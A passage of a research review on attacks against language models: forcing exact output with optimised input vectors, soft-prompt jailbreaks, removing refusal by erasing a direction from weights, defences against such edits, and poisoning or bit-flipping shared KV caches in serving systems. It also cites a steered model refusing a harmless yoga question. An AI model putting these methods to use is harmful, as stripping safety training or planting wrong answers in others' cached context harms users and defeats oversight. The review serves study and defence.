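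They also obtained exact text from other model families, averaging 402 tokens for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 774 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and 214 to 697 for Google's Gemma-3-4B, depending on the search.

*Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, June 2025) had already applied the stricter standard to shorter texts. It used 40 English passages from a recent blog post and 20 Spanish ones from a university website. The short English passages averaged 23 tokens, the long ones 213 and the Spanish ones 237. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced all 60 exactly. Each target included the end-of-text marker, so the attacker's vector also determined where the model should stop. In a further test, the model reproduced Spanish tweets containing hurtful language about minority groups.

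Smaller models did much worse in the same study. The 1-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 15 of the 20 short English passages but only one of the 20 long ones. Tarasov and colleagues forced an average of 402 tokens from a model of that size in the same family, so there were probably vectors for the long passages that the search failed to find. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a text cannot be forced.

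A vector trained to force a text also damages the model's other abilities if it is left in place. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how a described scene continues. Putting a trained vector before the full question reduced accuracy from 62% to 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a test that required the model to write its answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

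### How close the experiments come to the counting limit

Fort tested four of the same Pythia models as Kuratov and colleagues, though not always the same release. The table compares their results for random text with the counting limit, the most tokens that one vector has enough bits to select. The last column gives the average length of prose that Tarasov and colleagues forced without error.

| Model | Counting limit | Random tokens, half correct | Random words, 99% correct | Prose, all correct |
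|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 787 | 36 | 65 | 11 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,049 | 70 | 72 | 102 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,098 | 128 | 139 | 430 to 544 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,623 | 105 | 141 | not tested |

The two columns for random text agree closely for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, but this is partly luck. Kuratov and colleagues required 99% accuracy where Fort accepted 50%, which should have lowered their figures. But they also used random words, which are somewhat predictable, unlike Fort's random tokens, and searched longer for each text, which should have raised them. These differences offset one another in the middle of the table, but less well at either end.

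Both sets of results for random text reach only 4% to 8% of the counting limit. Fort's attack resistance, *χ*, is the reciprocal of this fraction, so a *χ* of 16 means that the attacker reached a sixteenth of the limit.

Newer models come closer to the limit. For Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 3,862 tokens, so 792 tokens of random words are 21% of it and 1,568 tokens of prose are 41%. The figure for prose is too high because the limit treats every token as equally hard to specify. Kuratov and colleagues therefore prefer to count only the tokens that the model gets right with the vector but not without it. By that count, the shares are 16% for random words and 28% for prose.

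Most of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's advantage over the 3-billion-parameter one comes from its wider vectors. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that the larger model uses its vector considerably better, because they list the same width, 4,096 numbers, for both. The smaller model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, as Sastre and Rosá report. With the correct width, both models use 16% of their limit on random words, and on prose the smaller model uses 25% and the larger 28%.

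Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in search quality. Kuratov and colleagues got 160 tokens of prose from Pythia-1.4B at 99% accuracy, while Tarasov and colleagues got about three times as many with no errors. Tarasov and colleagues raised their own average for that model from 188 tokens to 558 by changing one search setting. On Pythia-160M, however, they got only 11 tokens, compared with the 80 that Kuratov and colleagues had reported. The measured lengths are best read as lower bounds on how much text a vector can produce. Better searches will probably raise them, but by how much is unknown, since no trained model is likely to use every bit in the vector.

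### Forcing every token at once

In ordinary generation, each forced token joins the context and helps the model predict the next one. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, tested whether a model could produce a chosen text without this help. They filled the input with one trained vector followed by many copies of a second, ran the model once, and read its prediction at every position. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of prose or 512 tokens of random words, with 99% of tokens correct. For prose, this is about half the length that ordinary generation allows.

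One vector repeated at every position could not reliably produce even a two-token text. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the two vectors have different functions, but the failure also follows from how attention works. In models such as Llama, position affects only how queries match keys. If every position holds the same vector, attention therefore averages identical values, and the result is the same however it weights them. The model then makes the same prediction at every position. With a different vector in the first position, the average can change from one position to the next, and so can the predicted token.

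This experiment shows that an attacker can force a text without the model reading its own earlier words. An error in one token doesn't affect the others, because no prediction feeds into the next. But the attacker has to set the vector at every input position and read the predictions in a way that ordinary chat services don't. Mezentsev and Oseledets see no immediate practical use for the method. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem also assumes that the attacker controls every input vector, and in this experiment two distinct vectors were enough to force hundreds of tokens.

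### Distance, precision and size

A perturbation near the start of a conversation would be more dangerous if it could control text much later. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M by placing random tokens between the altered vector and the target. Separations of up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference. Beyond that, control declined slowly, and at 2,000 tokens one vector controlled about 8 target tokens instead of 24.

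Tarasov and colleagues found no decline in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face. They placed between 128 and 1,024 tokens of ordinary prose after the vector and forced the text that came next. They forced an average of 353 to 364 tokens at each length, compared with 335 with nothing in between. The model was about 24 times larger than Fort's, and the intervening text was prose rather than random tokens, so either difference could explain the different results. Long contexts therefore can't be relied on to remove the effect of an early change.

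The attacker also has to write the numbers fairly accurately. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, repeated the one-pass experiment on the 1-billion-parameter Llama with a looser 90% standard. They added noise to the first of the two trained vectors, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the vector's length. The more noise they added, the fewer tokens came out right, and the type of noise made little difference. Someone who could only corrupt memory at random, or set the numbers approximately, would have less control than in the main reported results.

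Many different vectors can force the same text. Kuratov and colleagues ran the search repeatedly from different starting points and got widely scattered vectors. Tarasov and colleagues found vectors for the same text that were nearly at right angles to each other. A defender therefore could not block a particular text by looking for one known vector.

A check for unusual vectors might do better, but none of these experiments firmly limited the size of the attacker's change, as is standard in research on images. Fort listed size limits as future work in 2023. The closest evidence comes from Bondarenko and colleagues, who tried to keep the first trained vector similar to a given embedding while it still produced the target text. When they pulled the vector weakly towards the embedding, it still produced most of the text but was no more similar to the embedding than chance. A stronger pull increased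 the similarity but substantially reduced accuracy. The embedding summarised a whole sentence and came from another model, so this doesn't show whether a vector could stay close to that of an ordinary token and still force a long text.

Nearly all the measurements also come from changing the input. Fort reports that changing activations in later layers worked equally well, but gives no detailed results.

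### Larger models and random sampling

The largest models in any of these experiments have 8 billion parameters, while the largest Llama model has 405 billion. Within the Llama family, control generally increased with model size. Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and retrained them briefly to repair the damage. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. Both results suggest that a frontier model would give an attacker at least as much control as an 8-billion-parameter one. But SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced more text with its first eight layers than with all 24, and Fort's multiplier was lower for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-1.4B.

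Fort and Kuratov et al. also used models without safety training. Jiang and Haghtalab's proof implies that such training can't make output vectors unreachable, but the training could make the right inputs harder to find. The exact-forcing results don't measure that effect.

These experiments also leave random sampling untested. They all tested whether the target token was the most probable one, which it can be with a probability of only 30% if every alternative is less likely. Under sampling, small shortfalls in probability add up over a long text. If each token of a 1,438-token passage had a probability of 99%, the full passage would appear about once in two million attempts. At 99.99% per token, it would appear 87% of the time. A 40-token text at 99% per token would appear in full in about two attempts out of three. The published lengths therefore don't apply to a service that samples its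 output, unless the attacker can raise the probabilities well above what these tests require.

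## Experiments that break safety training in open-weight models

An attacker who forces a model to emit an exact text learns nothing new, because they must already know the text, but one who only forces the model to comply with a request may learn something from its answer. The harm that open-weight models could do therefore depends mainly on how easily someone with the weights can defeat the refusal training.

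### What the attacker supplies and what the model supplies

Jiang and Haghtalab compare forcing a model to emit an exact text to making it repeat after you, and they rate the risk for language as moderate. An attacker can't use this to extract personal data or weapons knowledge they lack, because they would have to specify the text in detail first.

They consider the risk more severe for robots. An attacker may know exactly which path a drone must fly to hit an object at a destructive speed, and making the drone fly it does harm even though the attacker already knows the path. Their theorem on robot controllers implies that some set of observations, perhaps a video clip played to the robot, would produce almost any such path, but a real camera might never be able to record those observations.

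Jailbreaks that force only an agreeable opening need little control over the model's output. Specifying ten tokens in Llama 3.1 takes at most about 170 bits, a small fraction of the information that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from a single vector. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of a text an attacker must fix before the model supplies the rest, but in the experiments on refusal, a short opening was often enough.

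### Altered embeddings

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, which Meta trained to flag unsafe content. They left the weights and the harmful request unchanged and added one or more vectors after the request, without limiting how unusual the vectors could be. They chose the vectors only to make the model begin with an agreeable sentence, and the model wrote the rest.

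The main test counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase such as "I can't assist". The most generous measure counted a request as broken if any vector tried during the search got an answer. By that measure, vectors tailored to each request succeeded 100% of the time on every model, except in one test on Vicuna, where the rate was 99.4%. Success rates for Llama 2 were lower when measured only at the moment the model first produced the agreeable sentence. In one case, the rate was 68.5% by this measure and 100% by the more generous one.

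A single set of vectors could also work on many requests, including new ones. When Schwinn and colleagues searched for vectors using half of their requests and tested them on the other half, the generous measure again came close to 100% for all models. The vectors from the end of the search did worse than some found earlier.

They also compared this attack with fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. They used about 130 requests to find vectors for Llama 2 and tested both methods on the remaining three quarters of the set. Fine-tuning for 50 steps succeeded on 88.8% of requests. The vectors matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory and no examples of harmful answers. The five-point lead means little because it comes from comparing a single fine-tuning run with a longer search. The savings in memory and data matter more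 to someone with ordinary hardware.

Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so these success rates do not show that the answers were useful. They note that forcing an agreeable opening might lead a model to make things up. The altered vectors did not make the text less fluent, and a classifier rated it as significantly more toxic in three of the four models. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) also did not check whether answers were correct. It reports success rates of up to 96.43% from small changes to the embeddings of six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

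### One direction that controls refusal

Steering needs no separate search for each request. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) computed steering vectors from the difference between the activations of a model with safety training and one without. On 500 harmful instructions, steering cut Vicuna's refusals from 82% to 2%, but Llama 2's only from 76% to 48%. An optimised prompt, which needs no access to activations while the model runs, cut Llama 2's refusals to 16%. A steered model complied with a request for code to write spam emails, but the code was poor.

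Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations that controlled refusal in each of the 13 chat models they studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

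"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" proves that a small edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the refusal direction at every layer while the model runs. An attacker can therefore make a change that would last for one request permanent, and share the edited model as an ordinary file. Most later work on removing refusal edits the weights in this way.

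The edit worked less well on Llama 2 models when they were given their default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text that tells the model to be safe. The edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. Qwen models complied about equally often with or without a system prompt. System prompts give little protection here, because anyone running their own copy of a model can leave them out.

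Removing refusal had little effect on the models' abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a fourth test, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction, but this does not make the attack much harder. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Steering along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although erasing them left other components of refusal in place.

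Steering can also weaken safety training in models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering reduced the LLaDA models' refusals of harmful requests from about 98% to between 0% and 16%.

### How coarse steering is

Steering usually gives an attacker much less control than forcing exact text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Steering could shift the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries. Stronger steering made the models invent facts to fit the desired tone, and even stronger steering made them repeat the same few words. Larger models stayed coherent under stronger steering than smaller ones did.

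Braun and colleagues found toxic language the hardest to produce. Unless the prompt also asked for it, it appeared only when the steering was strong enough to ruin the text. They were adding a large vector to push the model towards something it had learned to avoid, whereas Arditi and colleagues erased a direction and let the model answer as it otherwise would. This difference may explain why Arditi and colleagues removed refusal so easily. They also found that erasing a direction disturbed the rest of the model less than adding one.

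Steering is imprecise, which can help an attacker, because a change meant for one purpose may also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered models to comply more with ordinary requests or to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. Both changes made every model tested less likely to refuse harmful requests, though JSON steering had a smaller effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and simple prompt attacks on the steered model raised it to 80%. A company that steers its own chatbot for harmless reasons could weaken the chatbot's safety training without noticing.

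### Recent open-weight models

The developer of a newer removal method has reported that simply erasing a refusal direction increasingly fails on recent models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this by comparing an older and a newer release in each of four model families. Three of the four methods tested remove one or a few refusal directions from the weights. The fourth, the newer method, adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones. An automatic judge then labelled the answers to 972 harmful requests that had not been used in the edits. The table gives the share refused before editing and after the most effective of the four methods.

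| Family | Older release: before | Older release: after | Newer release: before | Newer release: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2.5-32B, 3.8-27B) | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma (2-27B, 4-31B) | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo (2-32B, 3.1-32B) | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2409, 3.2) | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

No single method worked best on every model. Gemma 4 still refused 90.1% of requests after the simplest way of erasing a direction, but only 0.6% after the newer method. Qwen3.8 still refused 40.4% after the newer method and 14.0% after one of the direction-based methods. Someone who tested only one method could therefore conclude that a model's refusals are hard to remove when another method would remove most of them.

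Averaged over the direction-based methods, the refusal rate after editing ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher in the newer releases than in their predecessors. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. When Young repeated the edits on two smaller Qwen models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, so the table's smaller differences between generations may be due to chance.

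Young also limited how long the search could run and how far each edit could change the model's responses to harmless requests, so a more persistent attacker might reduce refusals further. Edited copies of Qwen3.8 and OLMo 3.1 that other people had already published refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, respectively, and their average scores on ability tests stayed within one point of the originals. Young's own edits changed average scores by −4.2 to +0.9 points.

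Some answers that aren't refusals are still harmless. A second classifier judged about 75% of the non-refusals from the edited models to be harmful, though nobody checked either classifier against human judgements of these outputs. The way success is measured can greatly affect the reported rate. Mishra and colleagues forced one agreeable word on Llama-3-8B and counted answers without a standard refusal phrase, which gave a success rate above 90%. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave the similar Llama-3.1-8B a longer agreeable opening and used a judge to detect harmful content. Success rose only from 13% to 20%. The two tests used different requests and openings, but part of the gap probably comes from answers that avoid the usual refusal phrases but are useless to the attacker.

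### Training that resists removal

Developers have tried to make safety training survive edits to the weights. Kuo and colleagues tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that fine-tuning on harmful material damages the model's general abilities. Neither is designed to stop an attacker who removes refusal without fine-tuning.

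Kuo and colleagues removed refusal directions from copies of Llama-3.1-8B protected with SEAM or TAR. They made 96 versions of the edit and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version produced a harmful answer. On the BeaverTails set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded for 85% of requests on the ordinary model, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. Before the attack, the two protected models had answered at most 5%.

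Trying 96 versions makes the attack look stronger than any single edit is. A single edit, chosen using a separate set of requests, succeeded for 58% of requests with SEAM but only 6% with TAR, barely more than with no attack. TAR's resistance, however, came with a much lower score on a broad test of knowledge, 47.4% compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

They then built their own defence, ART, which trains a model against simulated removal of its refusal direction. The next table shows how often attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in a separate set of experiments, again on BeaverTails.

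| Defence | Fine-tuning | Removing a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART reduced the success of the attack it was trained against but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding TAR helped with fine-tuning, but both attacks still succeeded on a large share of requests. TAR failed to block 83% of requests here and 26% in the earlier experiment, which used the same model family, size and benchmark. A defence's reported strength evidently depends heavily on the details of training and testing. ART also made a one-billion-parameter Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, when it had previously refused none.

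Other defences have reportedly worked better. According to Young's review, one kind of adversarial training cut the success rate of refusal removal on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Another defence, which plants misleading directions for the attacker to find, cut the success rate from 88.7% to 18%. Most such defences target attackers who estimate a refusal direction, so they may be less effective against methods that don't use one. Steering still defeated latent adversarial training in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

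All of these defences are meant to preserve refusal while leaving the harmful knowledge in the model. Kuo and colleagues argue that robust safety for open weights will require removing that knowledge. Young describes another approach, in which developers assume attackers will remove refusal and train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once they do. This makes the model's compliance less useful to attackers, who want information and can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

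### What altering activations adds for someone who holds the weights

People who download a model can type any text themselves, so forcing its output is of much use to them only when it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Even then, the output can draw only on what the model has already learned. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction greatly increased a model's rate of unsafe compliance, from 0.10 to 0.47, but only slightly improved its score on a set of security tasks, from 0.46 to 0.50.

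Before anyone studied refusal directions, attackers with a model's weights could already fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and, unlike fine-tuning on harmful data, needs no examples of harmful answers. They conclude that it "marginally lowers the bar" for breaking open models without substantially changing the risk of releasing them. That seems right for attackers who could already fine-tune. Wang and Shu report two different times for computing steering vectors for the largest Llama 2 model, under two hours in their table and almost 75 hours in their text.

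Editing a model is easier than training one, which matters more for people without the data or skill to train. But most of them don't need to edit anything, because many copies with refusal removed are already on public model-sharing sites. Thousands of people can download a copy that one competent person edited, so how hard the edit is for a beginner matters less than whether anyone can do it. Someone had already done it for several of the recent models that Young tested.

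Removing a direction helps an attacker most when the developer has tried to block fine-tuning. SEAM and TAR would have made misuse harder if fine-tuning were the only way to attack a model, but Kuo and colleagues got around both with a method that requires no training. If a developer relied on such a defence to justify releasing a dangerous model, a different, easier attack could defeat it.

Attackers can also use these methods against other people. Wang and Shu imagine someone who publishes a tampered model, or offers it as a service, so that unsuspecting users get worse answers to ordinary questions. In their tests, steering reduced the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by about 10 percentage points for every size of Llama 2. Fine-tuning could do the same damage, so the main safeguard is to get weights and serving software from a source that can show nobody has altered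 them.

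## Experiments on stored attention states in serving systems

An attacker can alter what a model writes for other people without changing its weights. Serving software stores the key and value vectors of text it has already processed, and many services reuse them when another request contains the same text. Since late 2025, several groups have tested what happens when these vectors are wrong. Some overwrote the vectors directly, as an intruder on the server might. Others only sent requests, as any customer can, and relied on the service to store the results.

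### Why services keep and share the cache

Before a model can write the first word of its answer, it must compute keys and values for every token in the prompt. With a long prompt, this causes most of the wait. Much of this work is repeated, because many prompts begin the same way. A company's chatbot puts the same instructions before every conversation, and each new message in a chat follows the whole earlier exchange. A server that stores the keys and values for this opening, or prefix, only has to compute them for the new text. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot reuse prefixes in their commercial services, as do the serving programs vLLM and SGLang.

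Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, describe how vLLM finds text it can reuse. It divides a prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and computes an identifier for each one, called a hash:

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, tokens in block *j*)

The function *H* turns its inputs into a short code, called a hash, that other inputs are extremely unlikely to share. Because the previous block's hash is one of the inputs, the hash of the third block depends on all 48 tokens so far. A match therefore means that two prompts are identical from the first token to the end of that block. vLLM keeps one copy of the block's vectors in memory, and every matching request reads that copy. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that when customers share a cache, the hash covers only the text, not who sent it.

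With prefix reuse, if two customers ask about the same document but one puts a sentence before it, the server must process the document again. Position-independent reuse avoids this by matching chunks of text wherever they appear in a prompt. This suits retrieval systems, which paste the same documents into many prompts in varying orders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, name LMCache as a commercial platform that already offers position-independent reuse.

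The same text gets different vectors depending on what comes before it. When "It closes at five" follows a paragraph about a library, for example, attention adds information about the library to the vectors for "It", which it wouldn't do after a paragraph about a bank. The keys and values include this information from the second layer on, so if a server stores them and reuses them in another prompt, they carry traces of text that the new prompt doesn't contain.

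The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different preceding texts almost surely give different vectors, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by placing various texts before the same passage. The passage's keys changed by about 50% on average and its values by about 25%. In a separate test, random changes of 20% were enough to alter the model's output.

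Developers of these systems knew that reuse made answers worse. Even without an attacker, it reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, from 73% to 58%. The usual remedy is to recompute the vectors for 10% to 20% of the reused tokens in their new context. Two published methods of choosing which tokens to recompute raised accuracy to between 66% and 68% when they recomputed 10% of the reused tokens.

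### Attackers who can write to the cache

The crudest attack is to damage the stored vectors. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) altered cached keys in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma models by adding random noise, setting them to zero or rotating them. They call this "malicious token injection", although it does not change the tokens. On a test of finding answers within a passage, strong damage reduced the score from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell by more than 23%. These results measure the drop in performance, and the attacker did not control what the models wrote instead.

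An attention score is the dot product of a query *q* and a key *k*, divided by √*d*, where *d* is the dimension of each vector. If an attacker adds *δ* to the key, the score changes by *q*·*δ*/√*d*, which is at most |*q*||*δ*|/√*d*. A small change to a key therefore has a limited effect on the attention scores in that layer. Setting a key to zero is a large change, so the bound allows a large effect.

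Flipping a single bit can also change a number greatly, because some of its bits determine its scale. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) used one flipped bit to make a model choose a given answer. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on three sets of multiple-choice questions and on a task that sorts questions into six types. For every model, task and possible answer, they found a place in the cache where a flip produced that answer to at least 97% of questions. Most success rates were 100%.

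The attacker in this study doesn't need the victim's weights. Al Nahian and colleagues used the public model from which the victim's version had been fine-tuned to choose where to flip the bit, and the same locations worked on both models. The flip leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged, and the model answers normally without it. They ran most of the tests in software but also reproduced the attack on a graphics card. Such reliable control is alarming in a model that approves loans or sorts medical cases. The control is also very narrow, since choosing one of six labels takes less than three bits of information.

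A bit flipped without a chosen target usually has a less dramatic effect. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated random flips in the cached values of a prefix shared by many requests to Qwen3-8B. Flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number almost never produced gibberish, but they changed some answers. In one answer, an atom's label changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The flips affected only requests with the damaged prefix, and the damage did not fade over thousands of later requests. One fault in a shared copy can therefore affect many customers, who have no reason to suspect it because the answers are still fluent.

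In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) replaced part of the cache with coherent vectors from another conversation, a method they call History Swapping. They asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters for a technical explanation of how to make espresso. Partway through the answer, they left the visible prompt unchanged but overwrote the most recent part of the cache with vectors that the same model had produced while explaining the life cycle of a star.

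The experiments covered 324 configurations, varying the model, the answer length, the timing of the swap, the amount of recent cache replaced and the layers changed. The model clearly changed topic in 64 of them, about 20%, and all 64 were runs that overwrote every layer. The listed settings imply 108 such runs, so about three in five succeeded. Changing only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic, though changing the last quarter sometimes disrupted details such as the numbering of a list.

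The timing and wording of the change were hard to predict. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing a quarter of the recent cache made the model switch from coffee to stars only after about 800 more tokens. Replacing half made it repeat "1000" until it ran out of space. Replacing three quarters made it switch to stars at once, but near the end it still wrote a table about espresso, apparently because the untouched part of the cache held a plan for one. All the runs used the same pair of topics, so the 20% figure may not apply to others.

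### Ordinary customers who plant misleading vectors

HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, needs no write access. For example, an attacker could send a company chatbot a help page that many employees ask about, with the attacker's own text in front of it. The service computes the page's vectors with that text in context and stores them. When another employee asks about the page, the service matches the page's text and loads the stored vectors. That employee's prompt contains none of the attacker's text, so a filter on the prompt has nothing to detect.

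The attack works only if the service reuses text at any position and shares its cache between customers. The page must also not be in the cache already, and the attacker's version must stay there until the victim's request arrives, both of which Zhang and colleagues assumed in their main experiments. They also gave the attacker an identical copy of the model, which is realistic when the service runs an open-weight model. The attacker prepares for a particular question and wrong answer but does not need to know the victim's exact wording. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased each question in five ways, the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time.

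The researchers took 200 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD, which cover general knowledge, and MedQA and PubMedQA, which cover medicine. The targets were short wrong answers. The target was the opposite answer for a yes-or-no question, a wrong option for a multiple-choice question, and something of the same kind as the right answer, such as another place name, for an open question. The poisoned passage made up 30% of the victim's context.

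Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% across Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, which matches the average in their main results for any change in the answer. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Both averages include systems that recomputed a tenth of the reused tokens. The attack depends on carefully chosen text. Plain misinformation placed before the passage produced the intended answer in only 23.5% of cases, and random text never did. Ordinary traces of earlier prompts may make answers worse, but they are unlikely to produce a specific falsehood.

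The planted vectors kept much of their effect when they were a small part of the context or far from the question. When the passage made up a tenth of the context, the attacker's answer appeared 67% of the time. With about 1,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the passage and the question, it appeared 55% of the time, and with about 2,000 tokens, 47%. In a programming test, Zhang and colleagues made the model begin its code with nonsense in 95.5% of cases on average, even when it picked tokens at random. This is rare evidence that such an attack can work under random sampling, though making a model write a broken program is much easier than making it write a specific one.

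Recomputing more of the passage weakened the attack but did not stop it. On HotpotQA, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 89% of the time when the system recomputed a tenth of the reused tokens, and 39% of the time when it recomputed half. An attacker who expected some recomputation could prepare for it and recover part of the lost success rate. Two existing defences that delete suspicious cache entries did less well: the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after they removed up to half of the entries. It succeeded 97% of the time against methods that compress the cache to save memory, probably because they keep the entries that most influence the answer.

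The attack produced the chosen answer much less often when the attacker had a different model from the service. Text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 37% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, and 32% to 41% of the time on two Qwen3 models. Among smaller models, it succeeded 42% to 46% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, it usually changed the answer but produced the chosen one less than a fifth of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs can therefore still change its answers, but has less control over what they become.

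Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, attacked experimental systems that save the cache from a model's past answers and load it when someone asks a similar question, so that the model can build on earlier reasoning. These systems discard the early reasoning and keep the cache for the final response. But the model computed the response's keys and values after reading that reasoning, so misleading reasoning can still affect the answers later users get.

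The attacker in this study uses only the chat interface and can choose which exchanges to save. Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on hard science questions and two sets of programming tasks. When the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, the model picked a particular wrong option, or wrote a working program with a particular flaw, 40% to 79% of the time. The saved response usually worked better with its original vectors than with vectors computed from its text alone, which shows that the discarded reasoning mattered.

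When the system had to retrieve saved entries for related questions, success fell to between 16% and 46%. Even these rates may overstate the attack's effect. The success rate on science questions was 20% to 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. The programming results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to write a specific flaw by chance. Zhu and colleagues also filled the store with the attacker's entries, whereas a real store would also hold many legitimate ones.

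A classifier that detects malicious instructions aimed at taking control of a model flagged only 1% of the saved responses. The responses contained a wrong answer but no such instructions, so this failure doesn't show that every text filter would miss them. A filter that checked the discarded reasoning might do better.

Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on their own models and tasks, where it succeeded in 2% to 68% of cases. They used a smaller search budget than Zhang and colleagues had, and planted the influence in a saved response instead of a shared document. Their results show that a 90% success rate depends on favourable conditions, but they don't refute the original result because the setups differed.

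### Whether reusing exact prefixes is secure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prefix reuse is secure against this kind of attack. They argue that keys and values depend only on the text so far, so if two prompts are identical up to some point, the stored vectors up to there are the ones the model would have computed afresh. An attacker who wants to influence them must change the prefix, and then it no longer matches the victim's. (Rounding can make the vectors differ slightly on a busy server, but attackers have no evident way to turn this into a chosen answer.)

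The argument holds only if the software matches prefixes correctly, the stored vectors stay intact and no state remains from another request. Bugs and memory faults have broken these conditions in practice. The model must also be the same in both cases, since the vectors depend on its weights as well as the text.

Many services run several versions of a model by adding small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to the same base model. vLLM, a common serving program, keeps the adapters apart in its own cache, but large services often add a second cache that many machines share. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three connections between vLLM and such caches and found that all three looked up entries without checking the adapter. A request for one adapter could therefore load vectors computed with another.

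One experiment used two adapters trained to give opposite labels to film reviews. When a model with one adapter loaded stored attention vectors from the other, its accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94% to 64%. In a test with longer reviews, 28.5% of the answers switched to the label the other adapter would have given. These changes occurred without an attack, after two customers sent the same text to different versions of the model. One customer received answers influenced by the other's version.

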